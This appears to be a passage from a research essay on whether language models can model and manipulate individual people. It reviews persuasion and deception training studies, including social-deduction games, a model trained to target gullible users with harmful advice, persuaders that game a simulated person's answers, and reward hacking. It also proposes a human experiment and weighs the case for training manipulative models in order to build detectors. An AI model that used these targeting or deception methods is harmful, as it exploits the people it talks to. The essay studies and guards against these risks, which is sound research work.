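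However, the researchers wrote gullibility or dependence into the susceptible users' descriptions, which weakens the test because real people rarely come with such a description. The targeting still worked when the prompt didn't state that these users were gullible. The test also involved no real users. When the model's training targeted only the 2%, its scores on standard tests for toxicity and excessive agreement with users did not change, so a model can learn such targeting without showing it in general tests.

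In other projects, the reward is a change in what the other party believes. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) trained persuader models with 3 billion parameters to take account of the other party. At each turn, the persuader received a list of likely objections to its claim and an estimate, from a separate small network, of how much the other party agreed with each one. Its main reward was the shift in the other party's stated agreement, adjusted for how far that agreement could have shifted. During training, the other party was Qwen2.5-7B. The averages below are for the persuader built on Qwen2.5-3B, over three sets of topics.

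| Model to persuade | Shift from untrained persuader | After reinforcement learning alone | After training with information about the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (training partner) | 8.4 points | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (new) | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 (new) | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

Information about the opponent helped a great deal against the training partner, but it gave no advantage over plain reinforcement learning against Llama. Against Phi-4, the fully trained persuader was barely better than the untrained one, and the persuader trained with plain reinforcement learning was worse. This suggests that plain reinforcement learning taught the persuader what worked on one model at the expense of arguments that work more widely. But a persuader built on Llama 3.2 3B did improve against Phi-4 after the full training, from 19.2 to 30.4 points.

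The only people who took part in the *ToMAP* study were experts who read 100 conversations and judged how far the persuaded model agreed at the end. Their judgements matched the model's own rating 78% of the time. This supports the study's measure of the model's attitude, but a person might have found the same arguments unconvincing.

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, went further and rewarded models for misleading others. They used a version of Among Us, a game in which four crewmates try to identify an imposter who is killing them. After each message, every surviving crewmate states how likely each player is to be the imposter. A crewmate who has just spoken earns

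r = B_after − B_before

where B is the sum of the probabilities that crewmates give to the true imposter. An imposter earns the opposite. If an imposter's message lowers three crewmates' suspicion from 50% to 30% each, B falls from 1.5 to 0.9 and the imposter gains 0.6.

The crewmates improved the most. Before this training, the model, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion parameters, won less than 20% of its games. The full training doubled the win rate of ordinary reinforcement learning. The imposters learned to accuse others and to copy the way crewmates talked, which sometimes worked, but crewmates won 51% to 56% of games against imposters trained specifically to beat them. The skills carried over to other room layouts and numbers of players, though the researchers did not test them in another game or against people.

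In a 2026 successor, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues), the persuader had to find out why each simulated person was resisting. The hidden reason could be a firm belief, a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure, for example. The persuader, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, earned a reward for the final decision and a smaller one whenever the person's private answers to three questions became more favourable. One question was whether the persuader had understood what really worried them.

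In 120 new scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time. The best of five models without this training, one of which was the model it was trained from, reached 25.8%. On a smaller set of scenarios, the persuader won 75% acceptance from one unfamiliar model and 45% from another, beating the untrained persuaders both times. It opened with a question about the other party's concerns in about 80% of conversations, then moved to concrete plans and requests for a decision. o1-preview lacked this habit in MindGames. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern without the training, so the sequence of moves can't explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues leave open whether any of this would work on people.

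### When the trained systems met people

Training on simulated people can produce gains that carry over to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. In the most complete version of the training, the models also learned to predict what each audience member would think of a message. El and Zou then showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B and one from the original. People chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% measured with simulated customers.

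The gain was small but seems to have transferred in full. It came with a rise in the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product, from 2.3% to 2.6%. The model wrote one text for everyone, so this is evidence for the lowest grade of adversarial modelling, though here the system used an imitation of the audience to learn for itself what most people like.

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) tested agents in a party game played through conversation. The agents combined a language model with a strategy learned by reinforcement learning, and they never trained with people. When one of them joined six human players, it won about as often as a human in the same seat, even though the other players knew which one was the AI.

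In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 72 billion parameters to play Werewolf. The model first learned to imitate 17 expert players from 331 games with notes on the players' reasoning. It then played against a varied pool of other models, and the researchers rewarded individual moves according to rules of good play, the other players' votes and fact checks by another model. Against a team of people who had each played over a thousand games, the model won 12 of 20 games, including seven of the ten in which it played all the werewolves.

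Twenty games are too few to rank the two sides, because a 60% score is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 78%. They do show that a trained language model can compete with skilled people who expect deception. It is harder to say how much the training contributed, since no untrained model played the same match. The final stage of training raised the average win rate against other models from 54.6% to 61.0%. The model also did well in a version of the game with a role it had not trained on, although GPT-4o scored about the same.

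These wins don't show that the model read particular opponents. As in Mafia, sounding like everyone else may have been enough to win. When the researchers asked players which of the others were AI, the players were right about this model only 48.9% of the time. In a separate, more informative test, the models were given records of human games. The untrained model assigned players to the correct side 63.9% of the time and the trained one 78.4%, slightly above the human players' 76.1%.

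In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement in Avalon, another hidden-role game. They trained Qwen3-8B on up to 1,000 examples of an investigator's reasoning about who was lying and what each suspect wanted others to believe. The trained model detected deceivers about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 in games that language models had written. In 20 games played by humans, every trained version was more accurate than the untrained model. But the model only had to read the discussion, so it may still be unable to deceive other players well.

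### People are poor training partners

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people can provide. To choose the best adversary for their choice task, Dezfouli and colleagues compared 18 settings at nine points in training, with 2,000 simulated games for each combination. Those 324,000 games, which don't include the training itself, would have taken people 27,000 hours at five minutes a game.

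People also remember being tricked and will react differently the next time, so a learner can't try a hundred variations on the same person under the same conditions. With a program, researchers can restore the starting point after every attempt. Liu and colleagues could even ask the simulated person for a private opinion after each message and then delete the question so that it never influenced the conversation, which is impossible with a human victim.

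The learner therefore has to practise on a surrogate, and it may learn to exploit the surrogate's errors instead of people's weaknesses. The risk grows with the number of options the learner can search. Suppose that four messages would each shift a person's opinion by 2 points, and that the surrogate's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the four estimates will be about 5 points, on average. With 1,000 such messages, the highest estimate will average nearly 12 points, although the message's real effect is still 2.

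Training can also push the surrogate into situations its data didn't cover. People in the trust game data had played against a random partner, for instance, so the data contained few examples of how people respond to a long run of calculated generosity. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their surrogates small partly for this reason. In the choice task, the adversary scored 76.4% on the surrogate and 70% on people, so it kept about three quarters of its advantage over an even split. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may simply have differed from those in the training data, which would also lower the adversary's score on people.

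Some of the language-model projects produced much worse failures of this kind. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the only player who spoke, the imposter. This gave them a nearly perfect record in the first round of training, but it would have failed against an imposter who knew the convention or alongside a crewmate who didn't. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed. Liu and colleagues saw a subtler version. When they gave too much weight to the simulated person's private answers, the persuader made those answers just as favourable as before, but the rate of full acceptance fell from 52.5% to 30.0%.

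### Whether better surrogates would narrow the gap

Surrogates appear to be improving. Centaur, trained on millions of human choices, predicts the choices of people outside its training data better than older psychological models do. Researchers are also building surrogates for the situations that matter most here. *UserLM-R1* (2026) criticizes tests of simulated users for usually assuming a cooperative partner, and adds 220 cases in which an agent uses tactics such as false urgency to make the simulated user give up a goal. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) checks its simulator against conversations between people, in which persuaders earned a dollar for every 20 points they moved their partner. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) adds psychological models of decision-making to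 such simulations.

Better average accuracy is not enough, though, because an adversary looks for the surrogate's errors. A surrogate could predict 99% of ordinary replies correctly and still have one absurd weakness, which reinforcement learning would tend to find. Many current surrogates are chatbots playing a role, and their training as assistants has made them worse at predicting people. Even Centaur adapted only weakly when it had to generate a whole series of choices.

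Varied training partners help, since a trick that works on all of them is less likely to depend on one partner's quirks. Ye and colleagues compared two smaller versions of their Werewolf model, trained on the same amount of data. The version that had played only against itself won 44% of its games against GPT-4o, and the version that had played against many different models won 63%. But language models may all be wrong about people in the same way, and training against a variety of them would not expose that error.

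The surrogate can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because a developer could generate a hundred candidate strategies in simulation, try them on a few thousand people and keep the ones that work. Dezfouli and colleagues describe a more systematic version, in which researchers retrain the surrogate on people's reactions to the adversary and repeat the process until the desired behaviour appears. They expect this to succeed often but did not test it.

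A company with many users could also train a model directly on people, learning a little from each of millions of conversations instead of a lot from one person. A predictor trained on real changes of opinion has already made models more persuasive. Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback is free for developers and that some already retrain models on it repeatedly. Such data would show which approaches work on which kinds of people, but it would be less useful for learning how one wary individual reacts to a third or fourth attempt, because few users would stay that long.

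The surrogate problem is therefore a serious obstacle to exploiting a suspicious person over a long exchange, but a minor one for short messages and simple tasks. El and Zou's sales pitches were as effective on real customers as on simulated ones, while effectiveness in the choice task fell by about a quarter with real people. No comparable figure exists for the trained persuaders that hold conversations, because they have been tested only on language models.

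### Drawing out an ability or creating a new one

When a model improves after dedicated training, it may have acquired a new ability or begun to use one it already had. A model trained on millions of accounts of quarrels, frauds and negotiations may have learned a great deal about what makes people give in, but rarely apply it in conversation. Training that draws out such a *latent* ability is a form of elicitation.

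Whether training brings out a latent ability or creates a new one, the result would refute the claim that the architecture rules out adversarial modelling. If the ability is latent, models that people can already download have it, and anyone who can do a little fine-tuning can bring it out. If training has to create it, the sceptics are right about present models, and a would-be manipulator needs a large supply of human data or a good surrogate.

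| Evidence | If the ability was latent | If training created it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | A few hundred examples produce most of the gain | The gain keeps growing with many more examples |
| Speed of learning | Performance jumps early and levels off | Performance rises gradually |
| Transfer | The gain extends to new people, topics and tasks | The gain is mostly confined to the training task |
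| Results before training | Some prompt or tool already produces good performance | No prompt produces it |

Learning quickly from little data doesn't establish that a model already had the ability, because a model can also learn a simple trick from a few examples, such as distrusting whoever speaks first. Testing the model in a different game helps rule this out, since such a trick should fail there. Another check is to train a network of the same design on the same examples, starting from random weights. If it does equally well, the skill came from the examples, and pretraining had little to do with it.

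By these standards, Dezfouli and colleagues created a new ability. Their networks started from random weights, and the skill they learned was so narrow that it nearly disappeared against a different kind of learner.

The language models look more like cases of elicitation, at least in reading people. The 72-billion-parameter Werewolf model got better at identifying players' sides only while it was learning from experts, through 331 annotated games and some written strategy guides. By the end of that stage it was right 79.3% of the time. *AVCORP* needed no more than 1,000 examples, and the improvement carried over from invented discussions to human ones. But stronger models had written those examples, so the smaller model may have copied a skill it didn't have before. The fine-tuned models that inferred hidden facts with up to 74% accuracy would be better evidence if they could do the same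 with people who had real secrets.

Williams and colleagues' model also fits the latent pattern, since it learned within a few rounds and its behaviour spread to other situations. But the training may have changed mostly its propensity to exploit people. A language model can presumably recognise a description of a dependent or gullible person without special training, and its earlier safety training had discouraged it from taking advantage of one. The new training removed that restraint for the users the model was rewarded for exploiting.

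Using knowledge of an opponent over several turns may require dedicated training. Han and colleagues gave untrained models the same list of objections and estimates of agreement that their trained persuader received. With this information, the small Qwen model's score fell from 8.4 to 8.2 points and GPT-4o's rose from 10.2 to 11.7. After reinforcement learning, the same information raised the small model's score by almost 5 points. The untrained models gained little from the information, which suggests that training taught the persuader how to use it. But in MindGames, o1-preview planned around another player's beliefs without further training, once a menu prompted it to ask about them first.

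## The experiments that would settle the question

No study so far has combined everything needed to settle the question. Moore and colleagues tested a model on people whose values it had to find out, but the model had no special training, and those people usually lost nothing when it succeeded. Other groups have trained models to persuade over a whole conversation but have tested them only on other language models. The design of a better study depends on what a success and a failure would each prove.

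### Why one success outweighs many failures

Researchers need only one genuine case to show that a system can model people adversarially, but to show that it can't, they would have to rule out every prompt, tool and course of training that might work. When a model fails a test, the result only puts an upper bound on how often that model succeeds in that set-up.

Suppose a model plays 200 games against people and wins none. A model with a true success rate of about 1.5% would have a 5% chance of this result (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05), so 1.5% is the 95% upper limit on the success rate. The limit is tight, but it applies only to that model, with that prompt, against similar people. Changing the software around the model could raise the rate far above 1.5%. In MindGames, o1-preview won at most 20% of its HIDDEN games without a menu of actions and 80% with one.

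An experiment would prove that a system can model humans adversarially only if the system's success rate depended on information about the individual, in a way that neither luck nor a good general pitch could explain. Wins alone aren't enough, because a persuader who discloses facts at random wins some games of MindGames, and a good talker wins many more against people without learning anything about them. Even a success rate that did depend on the individual wouldn't show how reliable the ability was or how far it extended.

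### How far a failure should move a sceptic

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let A be the claim that present architectures can attain the ability, and F a failed test. Then

P(A | F) = P(F | A) P(A) / [P(F | A) P(A) + P(F | not A) P(not A)]

The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from data. They describe a sceptic who initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the ability is attainable.

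| Event | Chance of it if the ability is attainable | Chance of it if it is not | Probability afterwards that it is attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary released model fails | 60% | 95% | 21% |
| A model then fails after dedicated training | 10% | 95% | 3% |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.665), or about 0.21. The failure changes the probability little because a released model could easily fail even if the architecture allowed the ability. It might not generate questions, for instance, or might tend to give honest answers. Dedicated training removes many of these other causes of failure, so a second failure is much stronger evidence against the ability. The figure of 95% is below 100% because an experiment could seem to find the ability when it isn't there.

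Most of the failures on record are of the first kind, so the sceptical view should be held with low confidence. The number of failures doesn't make up for this, because they aren't independent. Five independent failures of released models would lower the probability from 30% to about 4%, but if all five models fail because their developers trained them to answer instead of asking, the fifth failure adds almost nothing to the first.

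A failure after training would also bring the two camps closer together. Someone who started at 70% would drop to 60% after the first failure and to 13% after the second.

On the same assumptions, a success by the released model would raise the sceptic's estimate from 30% to 77%, and a second success in an independent study would raise it to 96%. A single success therefore proves the ability only if the controls make a false alarm very unlikely.

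### A study that could decide it

MindGames with human targets is a good starting point, but it needs a real conflict of interest. Each participant would earn a small bonus for choosing whichever of three options was best for them, and the model would score only if they chose a worse one. A computer would randomly assign what each participant knows and values. An argument that worked on one person would then fail on the next, and the model couldn't have learned anyone's values from its training data.

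Before meeting the model, participants would discuss a few similar choices with a neutral program and then make them. The transcript would serve as each person's record, showing their values through their behaviour without stating them.

The model would then be given the target's own record, another participant's record or no record. Fluency, speed and a large supply of facts should help it about equally in all three arms, so a difference between the arms would show how much it gained from knowing about the individual. This control is essential with human targets, because o3 persuaded about half of them in the HIDDEN condition with disclosures that would almost never have persuaded a rational program.

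An experiment on charity appeals shows why the study needs both a wrong-record condition and a no-record condition. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, gave Americans a ten-cent bonus to divide between themselves and six cancer charities. The participants read short posts written by people or by GPT-4.5. Some posts suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some suited a person of the opposite type, and some were generic. In their first study, with 658 participants, the matched posts raised no more than the generic ones, and the mismatched posts raised less. Without the generic posts, the researchers could have mistaken the harm done by a mismatch for a benefit of personalisation. In their second study, with 642 participants, the matched posts raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones.

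Caffier and colleagues chose opposites for the mismatched posts, which probably made the penalty larger. In the decisive study, the wrong record should come from a randomly chosen participant.

The model could also learn about a person by talking to them, even with no record. To detect this, researchers could calculate whether the facts the model disclosed to each participant would have worked equally well on someone with another participant's values. If so, the model had not fitted its disclosures to each participant.

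Participants also need a chance to resist the model. Each would play several rounds against the same model and learn after every round what the best choice would have earned. They could then doubt the model, hold back information or lie about what they value. A random half would be told at the start which option the model would try to steer them toward. The model wouldn't be told who had this information, so it would have to infer this from their replies and change its approach.

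For the training arm, researchers would train a copy of the model on surrogate human models and then on a separate group of people, freeze its weights, and test it on new participants and new subjects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a simpler comparison. The study randomly assigned each participant to read either a neutral text or one written by a model from one of four training conditions, and it tailored every model's text to the reader in the same way. This isolates the effect of training, but every model had the profile of its actual reader, so the design can't show whether training improved how the models used it.

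A study of capability should also tell the model plainly to win. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies about public policy when the prompt asked for them, and in 8.8% when it gave only a covert goal. The study should also give the goal to the model itself, not to a character it is playing. In an exploratory test by Shkolnikov, a score assigned to the model shifted its preference for concealment by about 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, while its character's profits shifted it by only 1 and 3.

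Finally, human persuaders should play under the same conditions. If they gain nothing from the right record either, the record may contain too little information, or the game may be too hard.

### What each result would mean

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The released model wins more often with the right record than with a wrong one or none | The view that present models can already model people adversarially |
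| Only the trained model does so, with its weights frozen | The training version of the sceptical case |
| The trained model does so only when its weights keep changing during play | The architectural version |
| Neither model gains from the right record, but human persuaders do | The sceptical case in general, and the architectural version more than before |
| Both models win often, but equally often in all three arms and with disclosures that would suit anyone | The view that persuasion doesn't require a model of the individual |

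The third result needs an extra arm in which the model keeps learning during the session. Researchers would have to run this arm only if the frozen model failed.

If the model did better with the right record, that would show only that it can fit its actions to one person. Keeping this advantage in later rounds, as participants changed their behaviour, would be evidence of adaptation. To show the highest grade of adversarial modelling, the model would have to do well against the participants who knew its goal, by treating them differently from the rest. A model could pass the first test and fail the others, in which case both camps would be partly right.

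### How many people it would take

For two arms with success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of games needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With rates of 10% and 25%, the formula gives 97 games per arm. The 10% rate is close to chance in MindGames, and the 25% rate is slightly below what people achieved in the HIDDEN condition.

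| Success rates to tell apart | Games per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% and 25% | 97 |
| 40% and 55% | 170 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 |

The second row may be more realistic for human targets, since general persuasiveness alone could produce a 40% success rate. The third row shows how easily a study can miss a small advantage. A five-point gain from knowing the victim would be useful to a fraudster who contacts a million people, but a study with 97 games per arm would probably not detect it.

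Three kinds of record and two versions of the model make six groups, or 582 games at 97 per group. Several rounds with the same person are not independent, so the study would need about 582 people, each counted once. In their first experiment with human targets, Moore and colleagues could use only 184 of 413 games, mostly because the targets' first choices didn't fit their assigned values. At that rate, the study would have to recruit about 1,300 people to get 582 usable games. Using a practice round to screen out confused participants before random assignment would cost less.

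The smallest group in that experiment had 35 games. With groups of that size, a study would have only about a 39% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 25%.

Success in one country would be enough to prove that a system can model some people adversarially, but a system that failed there might still succeed elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

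### What access to the network would add

Behaviour alone can't show whether the model represents a person's values or has only learned which replies tend to go with which records. To find out, researchers would have to change the network's representation of those values, as they could with Amy's beliefs in the trading scenario.

Random assignment makes this easier, because the researchers know every participant's values and can train a probe to read them from the network. Suppose the probe finds that the model represents a participant as liking fast development, and the model is about to mention that its proposal speeds development up. The researchers could reverse that representation while leaving the conversation unchanged. If the model was using the representation to plan, it should now avoid the subject but still answer correctly when asked what the proposal does. An equally large change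 in a random direction should have no such effect.

This would also help explain why a model fails. If a probe can't find the participant's values in a model that loses, the model probably never inferred them. If the probe finds them but changing their representation doesn't affect what the model does, the model has the information but isn't using it, much as Sobotka and colleagues found in simpler games.

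Such tests require open weights or a developer's cooperation, so independent researchers can't run them on the strongest commercial models. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, since the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the network.

### What would change Ajeya Cotra's mind

Ajeya Cotra, who studied the risks of advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the kind of experiment that would move her views in Cold Takes' *Appendices* (2022). She was arguing that ordinary training methods would eventually lead to an AI takeover, so her criteria are about what training does with a capability, not about whether a model has one. They have four steps:

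1. Show that a model has a capability, such as recognising the colour red.
2. Describe further training that should reward its use, such as a reward for approaching red objects.
3. Predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple objects.
4. Show that the prediction was right.

Cotra wanted to see this many times and in different domains. She expected training to draw on any capability that earns reward, so anyone who expects otherwise is claiming to understand a specific way that training falls short. Correct predictions would support that claim.

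Sceptics could apply the same test to adversarial modelling. They would first show that a model can predict people's choices. Then they would describe training that rewards the model for using those predictions against people, and predict that it will learn something else, such as giving everyone more facts. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, that prediction would have been wrong, because the model learned to single out the users who would approve of harmful advice. Nobody has yet run this test with real people in open conversation.

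Cotra also doubted that she could learn much from experiments on the models of 2022. She compared them to aliens experimenting on mice to find out whether an approaching human spaceship is dangerous. Those models lacked the creativity and the awareness of their own situation that her argument was about. This objection is weaker now that models have invented false identities to get code approved, but it still applies when researchers test a small model and draw conclusions about large ones.

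By 2025 Cotra's criteria dealt more directly with capabilities. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, she and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discuss what would settle their disagreement about how fast AI can progress. Narayanan thinks much of the learning has to happen in real use. Cotra thinks practice in games and simulations might transfer to messier tasks, and she would look for that transfer, for learning from few examples, and for models that notice their own mistakes. Narayanan said the most convincing evidence against his view would be a real-world ability developed mostly in a laboratory. A model that outwitted real people after practising only on simulated ones would be a clear example.

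Cotra found no good measure of learning from few examples, because it is hard to confirm that a model doesn't already know what it seems to be learning. Randomly assigned values avoid this problem, at least for facts about the participant.

Cotra and Narayanan also give an example of a failure that could be misread. Narayanan plays rock-paper-scissors with new models in a chat and lets the model go first. He sees its move before choosing his own, so he always wins. One model, o3-mini, recognised that he was picking moves to counter it, but still confused taking turns with moving at the same time. Its losses would look like an inability to model an opponent, when they were at least partly due to misunderstanding the game. The decisive study should therefore check that the model understands the rules before counting its losses as evidence.

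### Consent and debriefing

Akbulut and colleagues state that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment on people, so they invented the investment funds, food supplements and non-profits that participants had to decide about, and put only small bonuses at stake. Afterwards, they told participants the truth in a video and a written explanation, and used a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood it. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

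The decisive study could use less deception by warning all participants on the consent form that their partner might be an AI, might have read a record of their earlier choices, and might gain when they chose badly. The warning would make people wary, but a study of adversarial modelling needs some wary participants anyway. A model that succeeded against them would be more impressive. If the model failed, researchers would still need to test people who hadn't been warned, which would raise harder questions about consent.

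Researchers could refund any bonus that a participant lost to the model. They would have to keep the refund secret until the experiment ends, since participants who knew about it would have no reason to be careful. An ethics committee would have to approve the secrecy. Assigned values also protect privacy, because the model never needs to learn what a participant really cares about.

A good debriefing might leave people better protected than before. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had acted out the training of a language model had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI than a control group. If half the control group were persuaded, about 37% of the participants who had done the exercise would be. They also responded differently to ethical requests and potentially malicious ones, rather than refusing everything. Such protection may not last. According to *Reviewing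 the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, teaching people about manipulation in advance is the best-supported defence, but its effects begin to fade after about two weeks.

### Whether to train manipulative models at all

The most informative arm of the study is also the most dangerous, because it requires someone to build a model that is good at exploiting people. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, argues for doing this deliberately. The proposal has four stages:

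1. In a secure setting, train a model to convince people of statements that the researchers know to be true or false.
2. Have a second model study the conversations and describe the manipulative techniques in terms that people can check.
3. Train a third, more limited model to detect those techniques and warn people about them.
4. Train the persuader again on people who have the detector's help, and repeat until it finds no new techniques.

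Developers would release the detector but never the persuader. They would repeat the process for each new generation of AI, so that the detector could already recognize the tricks a released model might discover. The detector could also learn how strongly each technique suggests a lie. For example, it might warn someone that a certain form of argument is used three times as often to support false claims as true ones.

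Davidson lists several weaknesses in the method. The techniques could leak before the defences were ready. A model that understood the purpose of the exercise might deliberately do badly. Some tricks may work only in one setting or be too subtle for people to understand. Experiments on people also take time. He doubts that the method would work for a superintelligent system, but thinks it might let people supervise somewhat more capable systems than they otherwise could.

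Readers of *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI*, the forum version of the proposal, raised further objections. One argued that success would give the techniques to criminals, autocrats and advertisers, that it might be harder to teach people to resist them than to use them, and that the knowledge would be dangerous until everyone had learned to resist. Davidson had compared the project to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, and this reader took the comparison as a reason not to pursue the project. Another asked whether the project would create techniques that nobody would otherwise have developed, but thought people might develop tools for mass deception anyway.

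The objection about misuse is strongest for techniques that work on almost everyone, since anyone could copy them from a transcript. Skill at reading individuals is harder to copy without the model's weights, but it is also harder to defend against in the way Davidson proposes. A model wins at MindGames by making a few true statements, and the harm comes from which facts it leaves out for that particular person. A detector that looks for suspicious passages would flag none of these statements. Davidson acknowledges that his method would similarly miss a model that tried to undermine a group by avoiding saying anything good about it.

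Researchers could reduce the risk by testing released models first. If one of them clearly exploits what it knows about individuals, the ability exists and nobody has to train a manipulative model to prove it. If they all fail, which would not rule the ability out, researchers could train a model on a narrow game with invented facts and small stakes, and keep its weights secure. A skill confined to such a game would be less useful to a fraudster but also weaker evidence about open conversation, so making the test more convincing would make the model more dangerous if it leaked.

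The reader who objected to gain-of-function research suggested that it might be best to record how easy or hard the results were to achieve and then destroy them. That would defeat Davidson's purpose, because a detector has to learn from the techniques. It would do less harm to a study of whether current architectures can acquire the ability, since the record would contain most of the answer, although other researchers would have to repeat the training to check it.
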